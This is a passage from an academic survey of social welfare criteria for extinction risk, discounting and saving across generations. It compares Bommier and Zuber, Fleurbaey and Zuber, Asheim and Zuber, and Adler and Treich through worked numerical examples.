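In the ten-generation gamble, with ε at 0.1, the safe course scores 6.513, success scores 9.637 and extinction scores 1. The break-even extinction probability solves

$$9.637\,(1-p) + p = 6.513,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.362. This is much more cautious than the expected EDE criterion's 0.639, and slightly more cautious than the 0.423 of summed ex post prioritarianism. Counting ninety past generations would leave it at 0.362, because the utilities of the dead multiply every option's remaining value by the same factor. Under the expected EDE criterion, the same ninety generations lower the break-even to 0.442.

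The number of later generations matters a great deal, however:

| | One later generation | Nine | Ninety-nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.362 | 0.00003 |
| ε = 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| ε = −0.1 | 0.667 | 0.859 | nearly 1 |

If there is only one later generation, no other generation shares its risk, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 2/3, that generation's own limit, whatever the value of ε. With ninety-nine later generations, a planner with a positive ε refuses any extinction risk above about 3 in 100,000, while one with a negative ε accepts almost any risk.

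Both figures are hard to accept. When ε is 0.1, no history can score more than 10, and a hundred generations at a utility of 1 already score 9.9997. Tripling the utility of ninety-nine of them would add almost nothing, while extinction would reduce the score to 1. When ε is −0.1, the score grows exponentially with the number of generations, so a long and rich future outweighs almost any risk of extinction. With the expected EDE criterion, a longer future only moves the break-even closer to 2/3.

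### A discount rate above the risk of extinction

Bommier and Zuber mainly wanted to know whether an impartial planner could discount the future at a higher rate than the annual risk of human extinction. Dasgupta and Heal's argument justifies discounting only at a rate equal to that risk, which Bommier and Zuber thought was well below the discount rates of 1 to 5 per cent a year that governments commonly use.

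Let $p$ now be the chance that humanity dies out between one generation and the next. If we separate the first generation from the rest, the product formula says that a history is worth $u_1$ plus $(1-\varepsilon u_1)$ times the value of what follows. What follows happens with probability $1-p$. So if $V_t$ is the value of everything from generation $t$ onwards, given that generation $t$ exists,

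$$V_t = u_t + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon u_t)\,V_{t+1}.$$

When all generations have the same utility $u$, a small gain to the next generation is therefore worth $(1-p)(1-\varepsilon u)$ times the same gain to the present one. The discount rate is 1 minus this factor:

$$1-(1-p)(1-\varepsilon u) = p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon u.$$

With an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent and εu of 1 per cent, the discount rate is about 1.1 per cent. The hundredth generation from now then counts 33 per cent as much as the present one, compared with 90 per cent if the planner discounted only for extinction.

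The rate stays above zero even as the risk approaches zero. If $p$ were one in a million, the rate would still be about 1 per cent. This seems to contradict anonymity, under which the planner has no preference for earlier generations. Bommier and Zuber explain that the expected number of generations, $1/p$, grows as the risk falls. Extinction becomes less likely but would destroy a longer expected future, and the two effects offset each other.

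When ε is positive, a gain to the present generation matters most if few other generations ever live. In the numerical case, the chance that the present generation is the last is 0.1 per cent, but that possibility accounts for 1.1 per cent of the weight on the present generation's gains. The next generation would not exist if the present generation were the last, so its gains have 1.1 per cent less weight. If the risk were ten times smaller, all short histories would be about ten times less likely, and their shares of the weight would barely change. A planner who knew exactly when humanity would end would not discount between generations that had the same utility.

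Bommier and Zuber describe the planner's motive as avoiding the worst history, in which only a few generations live and sacrifice most of what they have for successors who never come. This gives her a reason to save less, but it does not make her care much less about immediate survival. In the numerical case, the living generation should give up about 9.9 per cent of its utility to cut the immediate extinction risk from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, while a utilitarian would ask for 10 per cent. The figures are close because a positive ε lowers the value of everybody's gains in a long history, including those of the living, so the planner also counts their sacrifice as a smaller loss.

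It is less clear whether catastrophe avoidance can explain the discount rates that governments use. Each period in the model is a lifetime, so if a generation lasts 25 years, an εu of 0.1 adds only about 0.4 per cent a year to the discount rate. Adding 2 per cent a year would require an εu of about 0.4. Because εu has to stay below 1, no generation could then ever be more than 2.5 times as well off as the one whose εu is 0.4, which rules out even the modest prize in the ten-generation gamble.

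The rate also rises with utility, so a richer society discounts more. Bommier and Zuber show that the rate becomes constant if the difference between existing and not existing is much larger than any difference between rich and poor lives. They admit this assumption is disputable, because some economists think extreme poverty can be worse than never existing.

With a negative ε, the discount rate is lower than the extinction risk, but the planner may be unable to rank policies. If εu is −1 per cent and the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent, the value of the future grows faster with each generation than the risk reduces it, so the total is infinite. With this εu, the formula works only if the risk is above about 1 per cent per generation.

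### The price of avoiding catastrophe

Catastrophe avoidance favours realized inequality, as Fleurbaey points out, and in Bommier and Zuber's formula it does so even without risk. When ε is 0.1, two generations with well-being of 1 and 9 score 9.1, while two at 5 each score only 7.5. The formula treats the well-being of different generations as partial substitutes, so once one generation is well off, helping the other adds less to the score. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* confirms that the transfer principle rules out the catastrophe-avoiding form. Someone drawn to this subject by concern for equity between generations would have to give up a basic part of that concern to adopt this form.

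Another objection, which Bommier and Zuber credit to an editor, is that the planner would rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than give the last two an even chance of existing together. With ten possible generations at a utility of 1 each and ε at 0.1, losing the tenth for certain scores 6.126, while an even chance of losing both the ninth and the tenth scores 6.104. The expected number of generations is nine either way, but only the second option gives the tenth a chance of existing.

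This becomes more extreme when the future is long. At ε = 0.1, the planner would choose certain extinction after a hundred generations over a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction after the first, even if humanity would otherwise last for a thousand. She gives up almost nine hundred expected generations because she assigns almost no value to anything after the first hundred.

Bommier and Zuber argue that a planner should coordinate the risks people take so as to prevent undesirable outcomes for society, not only add up what each person wants. They quote Fishburn's remark that spreading risks would be especially "appealing if the fate of the human race were at stake". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly holds that a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths deserves priority over the certainty of 200 deaths, although the expected loss is the same. He thinks losing about two-thirds of the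 US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

These arguments are strongest when survivors can carry on something that would otherwise be lost. The US President and Vice President travel separately so that one accident cannot leave the country without either leader. Likewise, losing 200 million people would ruin the lives of many who survived. But a planner who already includes these effects in the survivors' utilities doesn't need a positive ε to account for them. The remaining argument is that whether humanity has a future matters more than how long that future is. A person could reasonably hold this view, and a score with an upper limit expresses it, but the same limit makes everything after the first hundred generations nearly worthless.

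The best-known reasons for preferring a shared fate also depend on the circumstances. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft to choose from, one of which is defective, but they don't know which. Each has the same chance of surviving however they split up, but if they fly together, there is little risk that any of them will have to mourn the others. Gajdos and colleagues suggest that soldiers might patrol a dangerous area together because death is easier to face in company. Generations that never exist neither mourn nor face death, so neither reason applies to them, and the argument for a shared fate has to rest on equality alone.

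### What people choose for others

Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies in which people made choices on behalf of others and found more evidence against catastrophe avoidance than for it. Of the 19 results on life-and-death choices in their working paper, 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, 3 point towards avoiding them, and 3 are mixed.

Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. Fischhoff gave participants a series of choices between a certain loss of life and a gamble, varying the number of deaths and their probability. At least 70 per cent chose the gamble in each case.

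Wording can reverse the result, though. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would leave exactly 400 dead, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When they described the outcomes as deaths, 78 per cent of respondents chose the gamble, but 72 per cent chose the certain outcome when they described them as lives saved. When Druckman later gave both figures, 43 per cent chose the certain outcome.

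Tests of Keeney's conflict have also produced contradictory results. In a follow-up note that shares his title, *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with small independent risks for everybody in it. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 participants approved of the certain death, the catastrophe-avoiding choice, when the group had 100 members. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of their 53 participants preferred the independent risks.

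Some of the evidence that people accept catastrophes may instead show a concern for equal treatment. Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. With equal doses, each islander would have a 10 per cent risk of dying. If only half of them got the serum, that half would have a 5 per cent risk and the others 15 per cent. All but one participant chose equal doses. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way, and equal doses raise the variance only from 8.75 to 9, so participants were hardly choosing a greater chance of catastrophe. They also said which option was fairer, and their answers almost perfectly matched their choices.

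Attitudes also depend on the hazard and on who is deciding. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when people chose between energy policies that included the risk of a nuclear accident, while Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators, though some of their answers may reflect their responsibility for local safety. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public gave priority to preventing frequent accidents that each kill one person, but administrators were about evenly divided.

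Drawing conclusions about extinction from any of this is risky, because most of the questions concern fewer than 1,000 people, nearly always with survivors, and the choices are hypothetical. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss the idea that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises. Someone who finds 1,000 deaths less than ten times as bad as 100 may do so because they cannot imagine the larger number, not because they have judged that the later deaths matter less. Bommier and Zuber, however, cite evidence in Keeney's article that many people would favour catastrophe avoidance for risks as large as the end of the world.

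### Leaving out the dead without favouring inequality

A planner can ignore how well the dead lived without adopting catastrophe avoidance. Among expected EDE criteria, the only alternative to utilitarianism that allows this is the multiplicative form from *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*. For a population of $n$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_s p(s)\prod_i \big(\alpha u_i(s)+\beta\big)^{1/n},$$

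where α and β are constants and $\alpha u+\beta$ is positive for every possible utility. The transfer principle then requires α to be positive. If α and β are both 1, for example, a planner adds 1 to each utility, multiplies the results together and takes the $n$th root. Apart from the root, this ranks prospects exactly as Bommier and Zuber's formula does with ε at −1.

In the ten-generation gamble, with never existing still counted as 0, this version breaks even at an extinction risk of 0.651. If the planner also counts ninety past generations, the break-even risk drops to 0.516, whether each had a utility of 1 or 8. The number of past generations still matters because it determines which root she takes, but their well-being no longer does.

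She could stop their number from mattering by taking the same root, say the $q$th, however many people she counts. But she would then respect shared expectations only for groups of exactly $q$ people. If $q$ is 9, the highest extinction risk she accepts is 2/3 when nine later generations are at stake, as they would want, but 0.8 when there are eighteen. If $q$ is 1, she follows Bommier and Zuber's formula with ε at −1 and accepts a 99.8 per cent risk of extinction for a chance of nine richer generations.

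If utilities can be any positive number, the most inequality-averse version of the multiplicative form is the geometric mean. A planner who wants stronger aversion has to assume a narrower range of utilities. To be more averse to inequality than $\varphi(u) = -1/u$ implies, for example, she has to assume that nobody could ever be twice as well off as anybody else. That range excludes zero, as the geometric mean does, so she can apply these more egalitarian versions to extinction only if she does not assign a utility of 0 to generations that never exist.

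## How to count generations that would never exist

Every break-even probability so far depends on giving a generation that never exists a utility of 0, the level at which a person is indifferent between living and not existing. But a planner who dislikes inequality can't so easily treat never existing like a life at that level. If humanity dies out in the ten-generation gamble and the missing generations count as zeros, one generation has 1, nine have 0, and the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is 0.01. If the missing generations are left out, the only generation has 1, so there is no inequality and the EDE is 1.

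A planner who applies equity to expectations also needs to know what each later generation can expect from the gamble, and it isn't obvious that someone who may never exist can expect anything.

### Chances of existing

In one case from Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, a couple live somewhere with poor prospects for children. They will have one child, who is equally likely to be a girl or a boy, and you can help them move to one of two places:

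| | If the child is a girl | If the child is a boy |
|---|---|---|
| Steady place | 60 | 60 |
| Uncertain place | 40 | 80 |

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think you should choose the steady place, because raising the girl from 40 to 60 matters more than raising the boy from 60 to 80. This judgement is hard to explain. Expected utility is the same in both places, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The girl and the boy will never both exist, so an egalitarian has no inequality to object to.

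One explanation is that each possible child has a chance of existing, and that never existing is worth 0. The girl then expects 30 from the steady place and 20 from the uncertain one, while the boy expects 30 and 40, so the steady place equalizes their expectations. Some philosophers consider this incoherent. They argue that if existing is better for the girl than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her, which is absurd because there would have been no "her". Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey accept a reply by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who argue that "better for" relates a person to two states of affairs, so it applies only if the person exists. Existing can then be better for someone who is alive, but it does not follow that never existing would have been worse for her.

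They reject the explanation because of what it implies in another case. Either Jane will exist, with a utility of 71, or Kathy will, with a utility of 70, and you choose the probability. It seems obvious that you should make Jane's existence certain. But an ex ante prioritarian who counts never existing as 0 and takes the square root of each person's expected utility would give Jane a probability of only 0.504. Even if Jane's utility would be 140, Kathy would still get a one-in-three chance. Near-equal chances are appropriate when two existing people compete for a good, since the loser had a claim to it, but nobody loses anything if Kathy never exists.

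The same argument undermines the ex ante verdict on the ten-generation gamble. At an extinction risk of 0.7, an ex ante prioritarian rejects the gamble because each later generation expects 0.9 from it, compared with 1 from the safe course. But the whole shortfall comes from the chance of not existing, and people who never exist cannot complain about that.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey therefore propose that a planner consider only the people who exist in each outcome, and what each of them could expect given that they exist. In the ten-generation gamble, each later generation then expects 3 from the gamble and 1 from the safe course, so the gamble offers it more at any extinction risk below 1. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey do not draw this conclusion, because their theory covers only cases where the number of people is the same whatever happens. Extending it to extinction would require a separate account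 of why the number of people matters.

### Better prospects, worse lives

A person's standing in Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's theory depends on her actual utility plus an amount that rises with her conditional expectation, but at a diminishing rate. Suppose this amount is the square root of that expectation. In the steady place, the child's total is 60 + √60, about 67.75. In the uncertain place, the girl's total is 40 + √40 and the boy's is 80 + √80, which average about 67.63, so the steady place is better. If both futures belonged to the same child, she would expect 60 in either place and the places would be equally good. Under this theory, a risk spread over two possible people is therefore worse than the same risk within one life.

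Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, argues that this can lead to choices that are worse whatever happens. He imagines a doctor whose patient may have a rare condition that determines which child she will have. The doctor cannot treat the condition but can ensure that the child is Cat, at a small cost to the child's utility:

| | Condition (0.55) | No condition (0.45) |
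|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Cat has 1 | Dan has 81 |
| Ensure it is Cat | Cat has 0 | Cat has 80 |

Doing nothing produces a better life whether or not the patient has the condition. But on the square-root version of the theory, doing nothing scores 41.6 and intervening scores 42, because intervening raises Cat's conditional expectation from 1 to 36. The theory therefore conflicts with statewise dominance, the principle Fleurbaey bases his case for the ex post approach on.

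A defender could say that Cat is better off with 0 and good prospects than with 1 and poor ones. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because it implies that if someone had secretly been buying you lottery tickets that never won, your life would have been much better than you thought.

He also objects to treating unequal conditional expectations as unfair. Suppose the patient has twins, and the doctor's choice cannot affect one of them, Eve. If the doctor does nothing, the twins are certain to have equal utilities, either 1 each with the condition or 81 each without it. When the condition has a probability of 0.2, Eve's conditional expectation is 65 and Cat's is 1. A planner who considers this difference unfair may intervene, even though one twin would then certainly be worse off than the other. Nebel doubts that the difference can give Cat a reasonable complaint, because new evidence that the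 condition was likely would shrink the difference without changing anyone's life.

He instead suggests person-affecting prioritarianism. On this view, a person can complain about a choice only if another option would have left her better off and the choice did not maximize her expected utility, given that she exists. Her complaint is stronger the more she lost and the worse off she is. The planner should choose the option with the weakest expected complaints, or the impartially best option if nobody would have a complaint.

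Suppose the same later people would exist whether the planner plays safe or gambles successfully. If she gambles and humanity dies out, the living generation has lost nothing and nobody else exists to complain. If she plays safe, later people can complain whenever the gamble would have succeeded. Complaints alone would therefore favour the gamble at any extinction risk below 1. More realistically, different people would exist under the two options, and nobody could complain about either. The choice would then depend on which option is impartially better. Nebel allows that goodness may need a more complicated account when the number of people differs, and that it may sometimes outweigh complaints, but he does not supply that account.

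In an abstract published by the Australian National University, Voorhoeve replies to Nebel and other critics. He argues that how good a possible person's prospects are when we decide to create them is essential to justifying that decision to them. This argument helps only when someone will exist to question the decision.

### Expectations under a description

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises a difficulty that also affects people who are certain to exist. She argues that what a person can expect depends on how we describe them. In an example from *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. She hears that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late, but she doesn't know which surname is whose. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. Their expected utilities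 are:

| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both patients expect more from the whole dose when they are identified by first name, but one of them expects less when the same two people are identified by surname. Ex ante Pareto therefore gives no definite answer until we specify which descriptions count. Restricting it to ordinary names does not help, because all four names are ordinary.

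There are two obvious ways to complete the principle. On the lenient reading, an option is better if everyone expects more from it under at least one set of descriptions. The paper shows that this is practically the same as utilitarianism, because the planner can nearly always construct descriptions that are equally likely to apply to anybody, so everyone expects the average. On the strict reading, which the paper favours, an option is better only if everyone expects more from it under every set of descriptions.

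The strict reading would remove the conflict between ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance in the earlier coin example, where one person got 1.1 and the other nothing, because the two people can also be described as "the winner" and "the loser", and the loser, so described, expects nothing from the coin. But it would make it harder to explain why lotteries are fair. Someone described as the loser had no more chance in a fair toss than if an official had already picked the winner.

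This problem is especially likely to arise with later generations, because a planner knows them only by description. "The couple's only child" is certain to exist and expects 60 in both places, so that description removes the reason to prefer the steady place. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey can reply that the girl and the boy are different people, but Alice and Belinda are different people too, and "Ms Smith" may turn out to be either. In the ten-generation gamble, "the third generation from now" has a chance of 1 − p of getting 3, while "the people who live after a successful gamble" are certain to get 3.

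### The EDE of those who exist

An ex post criterion avoids these questions, because the planner only needs to know who exists in each state and how well off they are. Fleurbaey and Zuber's EPEDE criteria (for "expected prioritarian equally distributed equivalent") extend the expected EDE criterion to populations of uncertain size. In each state, the planner counts everyone who ever lives and finds the EDE of their utilities, leaving out anybody who never exists. If $n$ people live in state $s$ and their EDE is $E(s)$, the state is worth

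$$V(s) = \alpha(n)\,E(s) + \beta(n),$$

where α(n) is positive. A prospect is worth the expected value of $V$. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that a ranking has this form, with a strictly concave priority function φ, if and only if it satisfies five conditions:

- Society's preferences obey expected utility theory.
- When nothing is uncertain, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, and it doesn't matter who is who.
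- When nothing is uncertain and the same people exist, an option is better if some people gain and nobody loses.
- When a fixed group of people always share the same utility, the planner follows their expected utility.
- When nothing is uncertain, people who are unaffected by a choice do not influence it.

The fourth condition, Pareto for equal risk, explains the shape of the formula. When $n$ people share a risk, the planner's score can follow their expected utility only if it is a linear function of their common utility, with slope α(n) and intercept β(n). The five conditions do not determine how the slope and intercept vary with $n$, so a planner still has to decide how much population size matters.

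Two further conditions narrow this down. One is that there is some utility $c$, at or above zero, such that enlarging a society where everyone has the same utility is bad below $c$ but not bad at or above it. The other concerns the critical level, the utility at which adding one more person leaves social welfare unchanged. It should be higher when the existing population is better off. Together with the first five, these conditions lead to

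$$V(s) = \alpha(n)\,\big(E(s) - c\big),$$

where α(n) increases with $n$ but α(n)/$n$ decreases. The intercept is now −α(n)$c$, because the size of a society where everyone lives at $c$ must make no difference.

The choice of $c$ and α determines whether a planner faces two well-known problems of population ethics. The Repugnant Conclusion, named by Derek Parfit, is that for any large population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. This can be avoided by subtracting a positive $c$ from each person's utility before adding. But that leads to the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population whose lives are all terrible, some larger population would be worse even though everyone in it had a life worth living. Fleurbaey and Zuber avoid the Very Sadistic Conclusion by setting $c$ at 0, and the Repugnant Conclusion by keeping α below an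 upper limit.

Suppose ten generations each have 100, and we want to know how many generations with 1 each would be better. With $c$ at 0 and α = n, any number above 1,000 would be. With α = √n, it would take more than 100,000. With a bounded weight such as α = n/(n + 10), no number is enough.

The critical level also depends on α. If nine generations have 1 each and φ is the square root, adding a tenth is an improvement if it has more than 0.24 when α = n, more than 0.55 when α = √n, and more than 1 when α is constant. These levels are above zero because a poor newcomer increases inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that if φ is strictly concave and the critical level does not depend on how well off the existing population is, then either larger populations are always better or adding people is never an improvement.

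Counting people who never exist as zeros is a case of the former. Under the square root, it ranks prospects exactly as an EPEDE criterion with α = n² and $c$ = 0 does. The critical level is then always 0, but just over a hundred generations at 1 rank above ten at 100, even though their total utility is only about a tenth as large. Nebel similarly remarks that ordinary prioritarianism leads to a particularly implausible version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

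### The gamble without the zeros

With $c$ at 0 and φ as the square root, the safe course in the ten-generation gamble is worth α(10), success is worth 2.752 × α(10), and extinction is worth α(1), because the living generation is the only one and has a utility of 1. The break-even extinction probability is therefore

$$p = \frac{2.752 - 1}{2.752 - \alpha(1)/\alpha(10)}.$$

The ratio α(1)/α(10) is the share of the safe course's value that would remain if humanity died out. It is a tenth when α = n, which gives a $p$ of 0.661, and about a third when α = √n, which gives a $p$ of 0.719. If α is constant, extinction is as good as the safe course and success is better than both, so the planner accepts any extinction probability below 1.

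Changing φ makes little difference in comparison:

| Population weight | No inequality aversion | Square root | Fifth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = n | 0.667 | 0.661 | 0.656 |
| α = √n | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| α constant | any risk below 1 | any risk below 1 | any risk below 1 |

Inequality aversion can affect only the value of success, where one generation has 1 and nine have 3, because there is no inequality on the safe course or if only one generation ever lives. The population weight determines how bad it is if nine generations never exist, which is most of what is at stake.

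If the planner counts only these ten generations, every criterion in Fleurbaey and Zuber's narrower family that uses the square root has a break-even risk above 0.661, because α(n)/$n$ has to decrease. A positive $c$ raises the break-even risk further. With $c$ at 0.5, it is 0.796 even in the limiting case of α = n, because the nine lives that the safe course makes possible are only slightly above the level at which an added life counts as an improvement.

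A constant α is hard to accept, because if the later generations had 0.9 on the safe course, that course would score about 0.91 and the planner would prefer certain extinction, which scores 1. When φ is also linear, the criterion is what Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, call ex-post average utilitarianism. They show that it can oppose the interests of everyone affected, even when the comparison involves no expectations for people who might not exist. Suppose a woman is certain to exist, and a fair coin decides whether nine other people also exist, with utility 1 each. The first option gives her 2 if she is alone and 0 if she has company. The second gives her 0 if she is alone and 10 if she has company. Her expected utility is 1 under the first option and 5 under the second, and nobody else is affected. But expected average utility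 is higher under the first option, at 1.45 compared with 0.95, because her utility counts for only a tenth as much when she has company.

Bounded weights can make extinction matter too little when history is long. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's framework, $n$ covers everyone who ever lives, including the dead. With α = n/(n + 10), the break-even is 0.682 if the planner counts only the ten generations, but 0.939 if she also counts ninety past generations that had 1 each. After ninety-one generations, α is close to its limit, so losing the next nine hardly matters. A weight that levels off much later, such as n/(n + 1,000), gives 0.623. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still give enough weight to extinction, a planner must choose a weight that is still far from its limit, which requires some idea of how many people have lived and how many more might.

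Counting past generations can even make extinction preferable. Suppose the ninety past generations had 2 each. With α = √n, certain extinction after the living generation scores 18.96, and adding nine more generations at 1 lowers the score to 18.85. Those nine generations would have lives worth living, but far enough below their ancestors' to fall under the critical level.

### The same person in another state as a different person

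Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, question whether later generations face risks at all. They argue that, for consequences centuries away, the relevant uncertainty is about the kind of society people will be born into rather than what might happen to them during their lives, so it will have resolved by the time they are born. Asheim and Zuber therefore treat someone who could have a good life in one state and a bad life in another as two possible people, each with their own probability of existing.

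Nobody then bears any risk, so a planner has no individual expectations to respect or overrule, and the choice between ex ante and ex post equity disappears. In the coin-toss prospects from the beginning, where two generations each get 1 or 0, same fate, opposite fates and fixed winner all involve the same possible people. In each prospect, the probabilities of the people who get 1 add up to 1, as do the probabilities of those who get 0, so all three prospects tie.

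Same fate and opposite fates tie because a planner who treats people in different states as different people cannot favour the first for its equality or the second for its fair chances. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should give up more to make two people equally well off if both will exist than if only one of them will. Asheim and Zuber's approach does not allow for that distinction either.

One objection to summed ex post prioritarianism is that it is paternalistic about shared risks. This objection doesn't apply if different people would exist in different states of the world, because then nobody bears the risk. The extra caution is then aversion to inequality between possible people.

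### Discounting by rank

Asheim and Zuber's criterion gives less weight to people the better off they are compared with others. The planner lines up all possible people from worst off to best off, and each takes up a length of the line equal to their probability of existing. The weight then falls at a constant rate δ along the line. With $u_r$ for the utility of whoever stands at position $r$, and $N$ for the expected number of people, a prospect scores

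$$\int_0^N e^{-\delta r}\big(g(u_r) - g(c)\big)\,dr,$$

where $g$ is an increasing function, concave if the planner follows the transfer principle.

The central axiom behind this formula compares prospects with the same expected number of people. One prospect is better than another if everyone in its line is at least as well off as whoever has the same position in the other line, and some are better off. Other axioms require that adding somebody better off or worse off than everyone else does not change how two prospects compare. Another limits how much society can gain by adding ever more people at a given utility, which rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.

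Take the ten-generation gamble with $g(u) = u$, $c$ = 0 and δ = 0.1. The safe course puts ten generations at 1 in the line and scores $10(1 - e^{-1})$, about 6.32. If the planner gambles, the living generation takes up the first unit of the line, and the later generations take up the next 9(1 − p) units, with a utility of 3. The two options are equally good when

$$10\,(1 - e^{-0.1}) + 30\,e^{-0.1}\big(1 - e^{-0.9(1-p)}\big) = 6.32,$$

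which gives a $p$ of about 0.755.

Without rank discounting, the break-even would be 2/3, as under utilitarianism. Discounting raises it because each further generation adds less to the score than the one before. On the safe course, the living generation adds 0.95 and the tenth adds 0.39, so a smaller but richer expected population compares more favourably. If $g$ is the square root instead, the break-even falls to 0.534.

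Counting ninety past generations at 1 as well leaves the figure at 0.755, because they rank first under both options and reduce everyone else's weight in the same proportion. Better-off ancestors do change it. If they had 2 each, certain extinction would score 19.0 and the safe course 13.7, because nine poorer generations would push the ancestors far down the ranking. The planner would then prefer humanity to end, as under the EPEDE criterion with α = √n.

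If everyone has the same utility, the score depends only on the expected number of people. Ten generations at utility 1 for certain are then as good as an even chance of nineteen generations or one. A planner who wants to avoid catastrophes would prefer the certain ten. The EPEDE criterion with α = √n also ranks the certain ten higher, at 3.16 compared with 2.68 for the gamble. Asheim and Zuber also point out that 10 billion people alive for 100 years would be exactly as good as 1 billion alive for 1,000 years. They acknowledge that people might prefer a larger society or more descendants.

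This neutrality applies only to the spread around a given expected number of generations. Increasing that number still has diminishing value. The first ten generations at 1 are worth 6.3, and the next ten add only 2.3.

As a result, the planner's choices can be inconsistent over time. Suppose an asteroid has an even chance of killing everyone after the living generation. If it misses, society chooses between the safe course and the gamble, which carries an extinction risk of 0.73. Before the outcome is known, planning to play safe scores 4.23 and planning to gamble scores 4.06. Once the asteroid has missed, playing safe scores 6.32 and gambling scores 6.81, so the planner abandons her plan. While the threat remained, each later generation took up only half as much of the line, so rank discounting reduced the value of the larger population less, which favored the safe course.

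Asheim and Zuber suggest two responses. First, the planner could let her choice depend on what might have happened, so that a society that had escaped an asteroid would judge later risks differently from one that had never been in danger. Epstein and Segal's ex ante planner also has to remember past dangers, so treating people in different states as different people does not remove that need. Second, the planner could anticipate that she will change her mind and choose the best plan that she would actually carry out, even if she originally ranked another higher. In the asteroid example, she would accept from the start that a society that survives will gamble.

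## What the criteria recommend on saving, discounting and climate

A society usually has to decide how much to consume now and how much to leave to later generations without knowing how well off they will be. It seldom stakes its whole future on one gamble. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, simplify this saving decision to sharing a cake.

### A cake of unknown size

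A planner decides how much of a cake the first generation eats before anyone knows the cake's size. The second generation gets the rest. Both get the same utility from the same amount, and the planner does not discount. If she knew the size, she would split the cake equally under any of the criteria, so any other split is due to the risk alone.

Suppose the cake is equally likely to be 6 or 14, and utility is the square root of the amount eaten, so that eating 4 gives a utility of 2. If the cake were certain to be 10, the average, each generation would eat 5. With the risk, the first generation gets the following amounts:

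| Planner | φ is the square root | Only the worst-off count |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 4.10 | 4.56 |
| Summed ex post prioritarian | 3.82 | 3.00 |
| Expected EDE | 3.93 | 3.00 |

The utilitarian gives the first generation less than 5 because the second one bears the risk. An extra slice is worth a lot more to the second generation if the cake turns out small, and only a little less if it turns out large. Economists call this extra saving precautionary.

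After the utilitarian split, the first generation has a utility of 1.98 and the second expects 2.31. An ex ante prioritarian wants to make these expectations more equal, so she moves some cake back to the first generation and saves less for the risky future. Adler and Treich prove that she always gives the first generation more than a utilitarian would if people become less averse to a given risk as they get richer, which is the usual assumption.

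A planner who adds up φ of realized utilities saves more than a utilitarian, because the utilitarian split would leave the second generation with only 2.07 if the cake is small. This result needs stronger assumptions. It holds if φ is a power function such as the square root and utility is consumption raised to a power between 0 and 1, but it can fail for poor societies with other choices of φ.

The expected EDE criterion recommends almost exactly what utilitarianism does. Adler and Treich show that the two agree for small risks when utility and φ are both power functions. Converting back into utility removes most of the caution that φ adds. The two criteria diverge under extreme aversion to inequality, when both ex post planners give the first generation only half of the smallest possible cake.

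The ordering still holds with three generations if the size becomes known after the first has eaten. The last two can then share the remainder equally, so a utilitarian or a summed ex post prioritarian usually lets the first generation eat more than if nobody learned the size in time. An ex ante prioritarian still gives the first generation more than a utilitarian does, but she may want to change her plan once she knows the size.

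These are the only results from the literature in this section that directly compare ex ante and ex post equity. Adler and Treich apply them to the argument that people should consume less energy today because the future climate is uncertain. Ex post prioritarianism strengthens that argument, while ex ante prioritarianism weakens it. They caution that the cake model is too simple for climate policy because it leaves out the build-up of pollution and how future risk grows with present consumption.

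The previous example also assumes that the second generation will exist. Suppose instead that the cake is certain to be 10, but there is an even chance that the second generation never exists and its share goes to waste. If never existing counts as 0, a utilitarian gives the first generation 8.00, an ex ante prioritarian 6.14, a summed ex post prioritarian 7.16 and an expected EDE planner 6.39. The ex ante prioritarian, who saved the least before, now saves the most. Under the utilitarian split, the second generation's expected utility would be only 0.71, compared with 2.83 for the first, so the ex ante prioritarian now gives priority to the second.

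Under an EPEDE criterion, which leaves people who never exist out of the EDE, the first generation gets 7.32 when the population weight is α = n, which is still less than under utilitarianism. So ex ante equity can have opposite effects on saving, depending on whether later generations face a risk to their wealth or to their existence.

### The Ramsey formula

Governments usually deal with saving and climate policy through a discount rate on consumption. This is the rate at which an extra dollar of consumption loses value as its date moves into the future. The standard formula comes from Ramsey's 1928 article:

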